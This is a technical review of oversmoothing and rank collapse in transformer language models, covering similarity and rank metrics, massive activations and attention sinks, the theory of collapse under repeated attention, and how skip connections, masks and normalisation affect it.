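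They tested several corrections by measuring how well the similarity of the corrected word vectors matched human ratings. Centring helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions have a very large spread as well as a large mean. Standardising, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best. It improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. The late layers then did about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent loss of quality had come largely from the way it was measured.

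Both corrections can mislead in a study of oversmoothing, depending on which mean one subtracts. The mean over a large body of text removes what all texts share. Subtracting a text's own mean also removes what its tokens have come to share through mixing, which is what the study is trying to measure. The remaining deviations sum to zero, and if they have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs of them is always −1/(n − 1) for n tokens, or −0.02 for 58 tokens, however close together the original vectors were. If the vectors have converged except for a tiny scatter, standardising also enlarges that scatter to normal size, because it divides by the standard deviation, and so hides the collapse. It is safer to also report the size of the deviations before rescaling.

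### One or two very long vectors

Effective rank has a different weakness. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in a decoder's token vectors can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a magnitude of about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at a layer were this large. They were in two fixed dimensions of the first token and of the first full stop or line break, if there was one. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

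Unlike the dominant dimensions above, which are large for tokens in general, these massive activations make one or two token vectors very long and leave the others unchanged. They also seem to act as constants that the model depends on. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced each value with its average over many texts, accuracy did not change.

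Newer models have massive activations too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that in Google's Gemma 3 they exceeded 65,536 and overflowed a common 16-bit number format. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced their onset to a single number in the input of one feed-forward layer, at a position fixed for each model. Once that number passes a certain size, the layer's output contains massive activations. Since a feed-forward layer processes each token separately, this step does not average across tokens.

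One long vector can sharply lower the effective rank. A set of 100 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, has an effective rank of 100. If one of them becomes 1,000 times longer, the effective rank falls to 2.05, or to 1.001 when calculated with squared singular values. The other 99 vectors have not changed, and the average cosine is still 0 because cosines don't depend on length.

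The same long vector can also hide a collapse. If the other 99 vectors all become identical, the ratio of deviation to mean stays at 9.9 (with the size of a matrix taken as the root of its summed squares), because the long vector determines both the deviation and the mean. The average cosine is now 0.98, so it is the better indicator of collapse here.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to explain two patterns in decoders. One is the attention sink, a token, usually the beginning-of-text marker, that receives most of the attention in many heads although it carries little meaning. The other is the "compression valley", a stretch of middle layers where the entropy of the squared singular values drops sharply.

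They proved a lower bound on the first singular value. Let L be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the summed squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the part of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

σ₁² ≥ L + αR

The square of the first singular value is the largest total that any one direction can capture. The first token's direction captures all of L and, by definition, αR of the rest, so the square is at least L + αR. All the squared singular values add up to L + R, so the first one's share is at least (L + αR) / (L + R). In the example with 100 tokens, L is 1,000,000, R is 99 and α is 0, so one direction has at least 99.99% of the total. The bound on the entropy follows from this share.

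They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems with their solutions through six decoders, from 410 million to about 8 billion parameters. At each layer they recorded the entropy, the length of the first token's vector and the share of sink heads, meaning heads in which that token received at least 30% of the attention on average. The vector typically became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer somewhere in the first six layers. Layer-to-layer changes in its length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads one layer later. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the entropy was almost equal to its theoretical bound.

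They also tested the cause directly by removing the first feed-forward layer's update to the first token in LLaMA3 8B and changing nothing else. The first token then stayed within twice the length of the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of sink heads, previously between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when all of them were removed. In some models the sinks persisted even without the compression, so the evidence linking the long vector to compression is stronger than the evidence linking it to sinks. The same compression occurs outside language. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a surge in token lengths and a drop in effective rank at layer 11 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences.

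Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that models mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. The theorem applies to the matrix with the long vector included and puts no limit on how varied the remaining rows are, so it does not establish that the middle layers compress the content of the other tokens. Testing whether the remaining rows have become alike requires recalculating the metric without the long vectors.

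Their own measurements also show that low entropy need not come from averaging. The spread of attention weights across tokens (higher means broader attention) fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 at about the point where the entropy of the token vectors dropped. The heads had shifted their attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they added very little to the other vectors, and mixing slowed as the vectors appeared to collapse.

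A first-token vector with a large norm may also have affected the GPT-2 result above. Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models whose massive activations occur at the first token. Such a token can dominate a sentence's mean vector, and Ethayarajh compared every word with that mean. GPT-2's other tokens could therefore be more alike than the result suggests.

### The rank of the attention matrix

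Some papers on rank collapse study the attention matrix A instead of the token vectors X. The rank of A describes how varied the rows of attention weights are. If every token has the same attention weights, all rows of A are equal and A has rank one.

Nait Saada and colleagues analysed A in an untrained transformer with random weights and input vectors at right angles to each other. As the text length n grows, the largest singular value of A tends to 1 while the second shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A almost surely still has full rank, but a single direction increasingly dominates it. A single layer without a skip connection then makes the output vectors alike. They call this "rank collapse in width" because it depends on the length of the text, and they measure it by the stable rank of the matrix of dot products between the output vectors, which tends to 1.

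Strict rank cannot detect collapse in a decoder's attention matrix A. A is triangular because of the causal mask and has positive entries on its diagonal, so it always has full rank, even if each token puts 99.9% of its attention on the first token.

With a skip connection, the rank of A can differ from the rank of the new token vectors. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W is the identity matrix, and both tokens attend equally to both positions. A then has rank one, and attention produces (0.5, 0.5) for each token. Adding this to the old vectors gives (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which still have rank two. The difference between the two vectors is unchanged, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.6. If each token instead attends only to itself, A has full rank, but vectors that already lie on one line through the origin stay on it.

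*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) subtracts the part that all token vectors share and calculates a participation ratio for the differences between tokens that pass through an attention step. A low value means attention compresses those differences. The skip connection then adds the old vectors back, so the token vectors may still be as varied after the layer as they were before it.

### The metrics compared

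| Metric | What it detects | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of deviation to mean | input convergence | a large shared component makes well-separated vectors look equal; one very long vector can hide the convergence of the others |
| Mean pairwise cosine | angle convergence | a shared component or a few dominant dimensions raise it; it ignores differences in length |
| Mean cosine minus the average across unrelated texts | similarity specific to one text | it is also zero if all texts collapse onto the same direction |
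| Mean cosine after centring or standardising | similarity beyond the common component | a text's own mean forces the result to about −1/(n − 1); standardising enlarges tiny scatter |
| Effective rank | number of directions in use; near 1 under rank collapse | one or two very long vectors pull it down; results differ between plain and squared singular values |
| Participation ratio | number of directions in use, with more weight on the large ones | very long vectors pull it down; many small directions hardly count |
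| Stable rank | how far the largest direction dominates | very long vectors pull it down; it does not show how the rest is spread over the other directions |
| Rank or singular values of A | how varied the rows of attention weights are | the skip connection can keep token vectors distinct when A is nearly rank one; a decoder's A always has full strict rank |

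## What repeated attention does on its own

Take away the skip connection, the feed-forward layers and the normalisation, and a layer with one head reduces to

X′ = A X W

Every new token vector is then a weighted average of the old ones, passed through W. We can ignore W for now and assume that the attention weights in "The bank raised rates" are the same in every layer, with none below 0.1. Each row of A then gives at least 0.1 to each of the four tokens. This shared 40% of the weight contributes the same vector at every position, so two positions can differ only through the other 60%. In any column of X, the gap between the largest and smallest value therefore shrinks to at most 60% of its size with each layer. After 12 layers, at most about 0.2% of the original gap remains.

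With n tokens and a smallest attention weight of ε, each layer multiplies the gap by at most 1 − nε. This bound holds even if the weights change from layer to layer, as long as none falls below ε. W applies the same transformation to every row, so it cannot separate tokens that have become equal.

This rate of decay is constant, as mathematicians have known for products of averaging matrices since the 1970s. In a transformer, however, A depends on the token vectors and changes as they grow more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed in *Attention is not all you need* that this dependence can make the collapse far faster.

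### Why the collapse speeds up

To deal with multiple heads, Dong and colleagues first split the network into chains of single heads. Each head acts on the summed output of the previous layer's heads, so multiplying everything out gives one term for each way of choosing one head per layer, which they call a path. Apart from a constant vector that is the same for every token, the output is

X(L) = Σ A(path) X W(path), summed over all paths

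A(path) is the product of the attention matrices along the path, and W(path) is the product of the W matrices. A product of averaging matrices is also an averaging matrix, so each path averages the input tokens and then applies W(path), which does not depend on the text. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 12¹² paths, about 8.9 trillion. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but Dong and colleagues argue that the differences between tokens shrink along each path faster than the number of paths grows.

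To see why, follow a single head. Write each token vector as a common vector m plus a deviation δ, and let B be the product of the query and key weights. Before the division by √k, the score of token i for token j is

(m + δᵢ) B (m + δⱼ)ᵀ = m B mᵀ + δᵢ B mᵀ + m B δⱼᵀ + δᵢ B δⱼᵀ

Adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the softmax output, a property called shift-invariance. The terms m B mᵀ and δᵢ B mᵀ therefore have no effect, because neither depends on j. The term m B δⱼᵀ is the same for every i, so it affects every token's scores in the same way. Only δᵢ B δⱼᵀ can make two tokens attend differently. It contains two deviations, so if all deviations shrink to a tenth of their size, it shrinks to a hundredth.

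Without that term, all rows of A would be identical, and a single layer would make all token vectors equal. When the term is small, the rows of A differ by roughly the square of the deviations. Averaging leaves the common vector m unchanged, so the new token vectors differ only because each row applies slightly different weights to the deviations. The new differences are therefore of the order of the old ones cubed, so small differences shrink further with each layer.

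Two tokens, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are enough to show this when B and W are the identity matrix and the scores are not divided by √k. Each token has a score of 2 with itself and 0 with the other, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The shared second coordinate adds 1 to every score, which doesn't change the weights, and averaging keeps it at 1. The first coordinates move towards each other.

| Layer | Weight on own vector | First coordinate after the layer | The same with weights fixed at 0.88 and 0.12 |
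|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.502 | 0.00024 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.50000003 | 0.000000000015 | 0.26 |

The two vectors start at right angles, and after five layers both are practically (0, 1). With fixed weights, a quarter of the original difference would remain.

### What the theorem guarantees

For one layer with one head, Dong and colleagues derive

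‖D′‖ ≤ c ‖D‖³

where D is the deviation matrix before the layer and D′ the one after it. The constant c is 4/√k times the size of B times the size of W. They measure the size of D by the geometric mean of its largest row sum and its largest column sum, ignoring signs. If c is large enough to cover every layer, applying the inequality L times gives

‖D(L)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖D(0)‖^(3^L)

Each layer cubes the previous layer's bound and multiplies it by c, so after L layers the exponent of c is 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−1) = (3^L − 1)/2. This exponent grows exponentially with depth, hence the phrase "doubly exponential" in the paper's title. With c = 0.5, the bound is as follows.

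| Layers | Exponent of c | Bound if the initial deviation is 1 | Bound if the initial deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 32 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.00012 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 40 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10¹² |

These are upper limits. A bound of 0.0625 means that the deviation is no larger than that and may be much smaller, while a bound of 16,384 is too large to be useful. The bound falls towards zero only if c‖D(0)‖² is below 1, so even with small weights the tokens must start fairly close together. With several heads, c is multiplied by the number of heads. For example, twelve heads raise c from 0.5 to 6, and the guarantee then requires an initial deviation below 0.41. The proof as written also replaces eˣ by 1 + 2x, which is a valid upper limit only for x up to about 1.26. Strictly, the proof therefore covers only inputs for which the last term in the score varies by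 less than that within a row.

Collapse can happen well outside these conditions. The two-token example has c = 4 and an initial deviation of about 1.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee collapse, but the tokens still collapse in five layers. Collapse can also fail to happen at any realistic depth. If the tokens start at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), each token's score for itself is 18 higher than its score for the other, so it puts only 0.0000015% of its weight on the other. One layer moves the first token's first coordinate from 3 to 2.9999999, and by a rough estimate the tokens would need almost a million layers to meet.

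The theorem also bounds only the absolute size of the deviations, whereas input convergence measures their size relative to the mean. Without the shared second coordinate, the tokens (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would both shrink towards zero, as the theorem describes, but still point in opposite directions.

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues measured the deviations relative to the size of the vectors. They removed the skip connections from BERT, XLNet and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through them. The relative deviations quickly became negligible in all three models, with both random and trained weights. The trained layers had learned with skip connections in place and had never received inputs like these, so the result does not show how a model trained without skip connections would behave.

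Dong and colleagues also trained a single layer to move two points along two circular arcs, one small step at a time, and then repeatedly fed it its own output. With attention alone, the two points converged instead of following their arcs. Increasing the hidden dimension from 32 to 128 slowed the convergence so much that it was hardly visible. They attribute this to the larger weight matrices, which increase c. Even a pure attention network can therefore keep its tokens apart for a long time if its weights are large enough.

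### Causal masks and local attention

The argument from shift-invariance requires every token to attend to the same set of tokens. In a decoder, the first token, "The", attends only to itself, so its row of A is always 1, 0, 0, 0 and the rows can never become identical. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tokens collapse anyway, using an argument closer to the one for fixed weights.

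They treat the mask as a map of who can attend to whom. The tokens converge to a common vector whenever there is at least one token whose information can reach all the others, either directly or through intermediate tokens. In a decoder this is the first token. Wu and colleagues also assume that each token can attend to itself, that the query and key weights stay below some limit, and that the product of the W matrices does not grow without bound. The deviation after L layers is then at most

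C (1 − ε^r)^(L/r)

where C is a constant and ε is the smallest weight on any permitted connection. The radius r is the number of steps that information from the best-placed token needs to reach the token furthest from it. Full attention and causal attention both have a radius of 1. If each of 128 tokens attends only to itself and its two neighbours, the radius is 64, and if it attends only to itself and the token before it, the radius is 127.

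This bound shrinks at a constant rate per layer, so it is weaker than the one for full attention. With a causal mask, convergence itself is limited to a constant rate, as the second token shows. Ignoring W, the first token's vector never changes. Each layer multiplies the difference between the second vector and the first by the weight that the second token gives itself. As the two vectors become alike, their scores become equal and this weight approaches one half. The difference then halves with each layer, and the feedback described by Dong and colleagues cannot make it shrink faster. Rotary position embeddings should remove the speed-up even without a mask, because they give identical vectors different scores at different distances. Most current language models have both a causal mask and rotary embeddings, so the doubly exponential rate does not apply to their attention layers, even considered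 in isolation.

The mask also determines which vector the tokens converge to. With full attention, it is an average to which every token contributes, whereas with a causal mask it can only be the first token's vector (multiplied by the W matrices). In a deep enough decoder made only of attention, every position would end up representing just the beginning-of-text marker.

For local attention, the formula is a poor guide to the actual speed of collapse. Three equal weights give an ε of 1/3, and with a radius of 64, ε^r is below 10⁻³⁰, so the guaranteed decay is practically zero. Small windows delay the collapse because they limit how far information travels in each layer. If each token attends only to itself and the token before it, then after 12 layers the last of 128 tokens has received nothing from the first 115. Averaging therefore cannot have made its vector converge with theirs, although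 neighbouring tokens may already be very similar.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia, using BERT stripped down to its attention layers. They compared full attention, a causal mask, and windows with one or two neighbours. The deviation fell exponentially under all four, but more slowly under the more local masks. They point out that local attention has a drawback, because the information a token needs may also take many layers to reach it.

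Dividing the attention scores by a smaller number increases the differences between them and concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. In experiments, this slowed the early stages of collapse, most of all with full attention and in the first layers.

### Longer texts and sharper attention

The divisor matters more as texts get longer. A token's attention weights sum to 1 however many tokens there are, so the weight on a high-scoring token shrinks as more tokens with moderate scores are added. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, calculated how much the scores must grow with text length to compensate.

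In their simplest model the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. The token vectors, scaled to length 1, all have the same cosine similarity ρ with one another, and the model multiplies this similarity by a factor β to get the score. A token's score is therefore β with itself and βρ with every other token, and the weight on its own vector is

e^β / (e^β + (n − 1) e^(βρ))

Suppose ρ is 0.5, β is 10, and only the number of tokens changes. Each token keeps 94% of the weight on its own vector when there are 10 tokens, 13% when there are 1,000, and only 0.15% when there are 100,000, at which point all tokens receive almost the same average. This is how attention contributes to the "collapse in width" that Nait Saada and colleagues described.

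Now let β = γ log n for a constant γ, so that e^β = n^γ. The outcome changes at γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 in this example. Below 2, attention becomes uniform as the text grows, and a single layer without a skip connection brings the cosine similarity between tokens to 1. Above 2, each token attends only to itself as the text grows, and the similarity stays at 0.5. At exactly 2, a token's own vector gets about half the weight at any text length, and the similarity rises to 0.8.

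Tokens in real texts are not all equally similar, so Chen and colleagues also allow cosine similarities to vary between two limits, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They find that β still has to grow in proportion to log n. Attention draws all tokens together if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ₁) and leaves them unchanged if γ is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). Between these two values, under a further assumption about how the similarities are distributed, each token attends mainly to a small set of similar tokens. When Chen and colleagues tested one attention layer on random vectors, they found a sharp transition in 512 dimensions and a gradual one in 2, where the similarities vary more.

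Several methods in use already scale the scores this way. Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, uses a factor proportional to log n, as do the methods SSMax and SWAN-GPT. YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts, uses (log n)². Chen and colleagues see their result as justifying YaRN too. But (log n)² eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so in their model YaRN's attention would become too narrow at some length. Multiplying (log n)² by a small constant could make that length longer than any used in practice.

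An analysis by Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) instead gives an amplification of √(log n). Chen and colleagues explain that it treats the attention scores as random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The largest score tends to be higher when more are drawn, so the best-matching tokens stand out more in a long text and need less amplification. In the model with fixed similarities, the best match never improves with length. Which analysis better describes a trained model depends on whether longer texts contain better matches.

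In Chen and colleagues' model, each token always matches itself best, so very sharp attention leaves the vectors unchanged. A trained head can give its highest score to another token, and sharper attention would then copy that token's vector instead. The vectors could stay distinct even though none of them still represented the word at its position.

### Clusters that form quickly and merge slowly

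Between full collapse and no change at all lies the case in which tokens form groups. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet have studied it in an idealised transformer, which Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, describe and extend. It treats the tokens as points on a sphere that attract one another, and depth as time. Each layer moves a token a little way towards the average of the tokens it attends to:

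dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ )

The weights aᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) and sum to 1 over j, as in ordinary attention. Pᵢ removes the part of the movement along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere. Besides attention, the model has a skip connection, which produces the small steps, and normalisation, which puts the tokens on the sphere, but it has no feed-forward layers. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are the identity in every layer.

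In this version the tokens eventually meet at a single point. Wu and colleagues report that they converge exponentially fast in the long run, and call the identity value matrix a strong assumption. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, a later paper by Geshkovski, Koubbi, Polyanskiy and Rigollet shows that the tokens can first stay near an arrangement of several clusters for an exponentially long time. These clusters are called metastable because they only look permanent.

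Two tokens again show the reason. If the angle between them is θ, it closes at the speed

2 sin θ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ)))

With β = 10 and one layer counted as one unit of time, two tokens 20 degrees apart come within 1 degree of each other in about three layers. Two tokens at right angles barely attend to each other, so they need about 1,100 layers to meet. The same formula holds for two tight groups of equal size, because each token has as many tokens to attend to in its own group as in the other. With β = 1, tokens at right angles start to close at about 31 degrees per layer and never form lasting groups.

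For the same reason, the tokens (3, 1) and (−3, 1) would have needed almost a million layers to meet. A network with 80 layers and β = 10 could show two clear groups from the first few layers to the last, even though the theory correctly predicts that they will eventually merge. A theorem about infinite depth can therefore be little help in predicting the clusters at layer 40.

In this model, each group consists of tokens that started close together, and the differences within a group disappear long before the groups merge. From a cluster, we could tell roughly where its tokens started, but we could no longer tell them apart. These results depend on every layer having the same weights. In a trained network, each layer has its own weights, so two groups that hardly attend to each other in one layer may be drawn together in the next. We therefore can't conclude from the model whether such clusters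 occur in trained networks.

### Two opposite clusters in a decoder

With other value matrices, the tokens need not end up at one point. The first token in a decoder, for example, attends only to itself, so each layer pulls its vector x towards Vx, where V is the value matrix. If V is symmetric with a single largest eigenvalue, the token gradually turns towards that eigenvalue's eigenvector, ξ, or its opposite, −ξ, depending on which side it started from.

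Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that if the weights are fixed and V has distinct positive eigenvalues, all other tokens also settle at ξ or −ξ for almost any starting position. They proved that when V is the identity, which singles out no direction, all tokens converge to the first one instead.

Nguyen and colleagues prove part of this conjecture and allow the weights to change with depth. Their abstract says that the two-cluster behaviour holds when the largest eigenvalue is positive, but the formal theorem is more limited. It assumes that

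- V is symmetric, with distinct eigenvalues and directions that do not change with depth;
- the query and key weights keep ξ separate from all other directions and satisfy a condition on their relative strength;
- the weights settle down as depth increases, and the largest eigenvalue of V stays positive in the limit;
- all earlier tokens have already converged to ξ or −ξ.

The last token then either comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ again and again, or ends up in the plane spanned by ξ and one other eigenvector of V. In that plane it also keeps returning to ξ or −ξ, except on at most one path for each course that its remaining coordinates can take. A token that keeps returning does not necessarily stay there. The theorem assumes that the earlier tokens have fully converged but does not conclude the same for the last one, so one cannot simply apply it token by token to a whole text.

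Without the positive eigenvalue, tokens may not converge to ξ or −ξ. Nguyen and colleagues construct an example with two tokens in two dimensions, where all of V's eigenvalues are negative and the second token settles elsewhere for a range of starting positions. They also write that their conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained transformers.

The two clusters did appear in a simulation that went beyond these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues passed 64 two-dimensional tokens through 5,000 identical blocks with random weights, four attention heads and normalisation. The tokens mostly gathered at two opposite points on the circle. If they sat exactly at two such points, with half at each, they would differ only in sign. That would be a rank collapse, even though their average cosine similarity would be only −0.016.

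## How the rest of the transformer slows, prevents or reverses smoothing

A transformer layer also adds attention's output to the old vectors, normalises them and passes each one through a feed-forward network. Each of these steps can affect whether tokens collapse, and the effect often depends on which kind of collapse one measures.

### Skip connections

In a network made only of attention, every route from input to output goes through every layer. A skip connection adds routes that bypass attention. In the path decomposition of Dong and colleagues, a path can now either go through one of the H heads at a layer or skip the layer. The number of paths that use attention in exactly l of the L layers is

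(L choose l) · H^l

A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 23 trillion paths through its attention heads and skip connections. Only one path skips every layer and 144 go through a single head, while more than three quarters use attention 11 or 12 times. The short paths are rare, but they involve little averaging, so they preserve most of the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that these short paths prevent collapse and that a deep transformer therefore behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

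Dong and colleagues prove a much weaker claim, that for infinitely many choices of weights the deviation at the output is at least as large as at the input, however deep the network. Their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention adds nothing and every layer returns its input. This shows that non-collapsing weights exist, but not that random initialisation or training will produce them. The long paths could still add such a large component shared by all tokens that the short paths hardly matter. They leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.

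A network with skip connections and zero weights avoids collapse, but only because its layers leave the tokens unchanged. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, cites a preprint's argument that skip connections prevent the harm associated with collapse only in combination with large weights. This is plausible, because with very small weights the tokens stay distinct but the layers barely change them, so a deep network can do little more than a shallow one.

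Cirrincione also claims that attention with a skip connection raises the rank of almost every input whose rank is not already full. Inputs without full rank are a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, so a statement about almost every input can be true even if it fails for all of them. An input whose tokens all have the same vector is a counterexample, because any weighted average of equal vectors is that same vector. Attention therefore gives every token the same output, and adding the skip connection leaves the tokens equal.

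Some experimental evidence suggests that skip connections help prevent rank collapse in trained networks. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes networks of 9 to 11 million parameters that collapsed when their skip connections were weakened. With the skip connections intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused collapse. An extra loss term meant to repair the collapsed networks produced a strong gradient, but almost none of it reached the attention weights that needed to change. Restoring the skip connections brought the rank back, but the loss did not return to the level of a healthy network.

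Other designs can also provide this protection. *Cutting the Skip* (2025), which aims to train transformers without skip connections, describes an earlier success by He and colleagues in 2023. They changed the attention block to keep the matrix of similarities between tokens from approaching rank one.

### Collapse despite skip connections

In *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues found that, at initialisation, tokens can become increasingly aligned in deeper layers even when the network has skip connections. They assume that each token initially attends equally to all others. Giorlandino and Goldt give update rules that make the cause clear in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2025).

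Let q be the average squared length of a token vector and p the average dot product of two different tokens, both divided by the number of dimensions. The typical cosine similarity is then p/q. In a long text with uniform attention, every token receives the same output. If the random value weights preserve length on average, this output has a squared length of about p. It is also nearly at right angles to the old vectors, so adding it through the skip connection gives

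q′ = q + p

p′ = p + p

The difference q − p stays the same while p doubles with each layer. If q starts at 1 and p at 0.1, then after 12 layers q is 410.5 and p is 409.6. The cosine similarity, p/q, has risen from 0.1 to 0.998.

The tokens have nearly collapsed as measured by cosine similarity or the ratio of deviation to mean, but their differences are intact because each layer has only added the same vector to all of them. In this case, the skip connection preserves the information in the tokens but does not stop the angles between them from shrinking.

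Scaling down the attention output slows the growth of the common part. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) recounts that others had found almost complete collapse within 12 layers at initialisation. It recommends multiplying each block's output by 1/√N, where N is the number of layers. In the example, p then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/N per layer, and by a factor of less than 2.72 over the whole network, whatever its depth. The cosine similarity ends at 0.22 in a 12-layer network and 0.23 in a 100-layer network. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) instead makes the strength of the skip connection a parameter, and gives conditions under which this rules out collapse at a finite depth.

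*Transformers Get Stable* also finds that dropout keeps the cosine similarity below 1. During training, dropout sets random entries to zero independently for each token, which makes the vectors differ. But this noise carries no information about the tokens, so a low cosine similarity under dropout is weak evidence that the network has preserved its input. Dropout is also normally switched off after training.

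Collapse at initialisation can prevent a network from learning. If all tokens have the same vector, attention returns the same average whatever the attention weights are, so changing the queries or keys has no effect on the output. Noci and colleagues show that this makes the gradients of the query and key weights vanishingly small.

### The sign of the value weights

The calculation above assumes fresh random value weights in every layer. If every layer uses the same W, the result depends on whether W preserves or reverses the direction of what attention adds. Dovonon and colleagues analyse this case with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of W is a direction that W only stretches or reverses, by a factor h. An eigenvector of A is a pattern across positions that attention only rescales, by a factor a. Let u be such a pattern, written as a column, and v such a direction, written as a row. If the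 token vectors are X = uv, one layer gives

X′ = X + A X W = uv + (Au)(vW) = uv + (a u)(h v) = (1 + h·a) X

The layer therefore multiplies this part of the token vectors by 1 + h·a. In the uniform part, every token has the same vector, so averaging changes nothing and a is 1. For non-uniform parts, a is smaller in magnitude. For example, if two tokens each put 0.6 of their attention on themselves and 0.4 on the other, attention shrinks the difference between their vectors to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its size, so a is 0.2.

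| | Uniform part after 12 layers (a = 1) | Non-uniform part after 12 layers (a = 0.2) | Change in non-uniform part relative to uniform part |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.5 | 1.5¹² = 130 | 1.1¹² = 3.1 | falls to 2.4% |
| h = −0.5 | 0.5¹² = 0.00024 | 0.9¹² = 0.28 | grows 1,157-fold |
| h = 0.5, no skip connection | 0.5¹² = 0.00024 | 0.1¹² = 10⁻¹² | falls to 0.0000004% |

With h = 0.5, the difference between the tokens triples, which satisfies the lower bound of Dong and colleagues. But their common part grows 130-fold, so the tokens still converge relative to their size. A lower bound on the absolute deviation therefore cannot rule out input convergence.

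With h = −0.5, each token subtracts half of the attention-weighted average from itself. This reverses smoothing because it removes more of what the tokens share than of what distinguishes them. The reversal requires the skip connection. Without it, the factors are h·a, and h cancels out of the ratio between the parts, so the uniform part always dominates in the end.

In practice, W has many eigenvalues, and after enough layers the combination of eigenvalues with the largest |1 + h·a| dominates. If this combination belongs to the uniform part, all three kinds of collapse occur. If a single non-uniform pattern dominates, the tokens approach different multiples of one vector, which is rank collapse without the other two kinds. Only a tie between suitable combinations keeps the rank above one in the limit. At 12 layers, near-ties matter too. If two parts grow by factors of 1.10 and 1.09 per layer,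 the ratio of the second to the first is still 90% of its initial value after 12 layers.

These results assume that every layer has the same attention matrix A and the same W, with no normalisation and no feed-forward layer. In a transformer, A changes as the token vectors change. Dovonon and colleagues also assume that all attention weights are positive, which excludes the causal mask of a decoder, and state that the eigenvalues of A then lie between −1 and 1. However, some positive attention matrices have complex eigenvalues, which the analysis leaves out. The derivation of 1 + h·a also holds for decoders, and is simpler there because the attention matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the weights that tokens put on themselves.

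To test whether the sign matters in full models, Dovonon and colleagues trained models with the eigenvalues of W restricted to either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. In a small image model trained on CIFAR100, negative eigenvalues reduced smoothing by all three measures and positive ones increased it. In models trained on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the restriction noticeably changed only the effective rank in later layers. In a BERT-style language model, negative eigenvalues lowered the cosine similarity somewhat but left the other two measures almost unchanged.

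The learned scales in the normalisation may be part of the reason. Under Pre-LN, a negative scale reverses the sign of the attention input but not of the skip connection, which has the same effect as reversing the sign of h. Under Post-LN, the scale applies to the sum of the skip connection and the attention output, so a negative value reverses the sign of both. A prediction of smoothing from the eigenvalues of a Pre-LN model therefore has to include the normalisation scales.

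### Normalisation

Dong and colleagues claim that layer normalisation "plays no role" in rank collapse. They treat it as multiplication from the right, which can be merged into W and cannot raise a matrix's rank. Wu and colleagues point out an error in this argument. Layer normalisation rescales the rows of X, one token at a time, whereas multiplying from the right rescales the columns, which are the features. Normalisation therefore has to multiply from the left, where it cannot be merged into W.

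Multiplying each row by its own non-zero number does not change the rank either, so Dong and colleagues' conclusion could still hold for a different reason. Cirrincione argues that a more exact version of it does hold. If normalisation adds no bias and none of its learned scales is zero, dividing each vector by its standard deviation and multiplying by the scales cannot change the rank. Subtracting each vector's mean changes the rank only if some combination of the token vectors has the same non-zero value in every feature.

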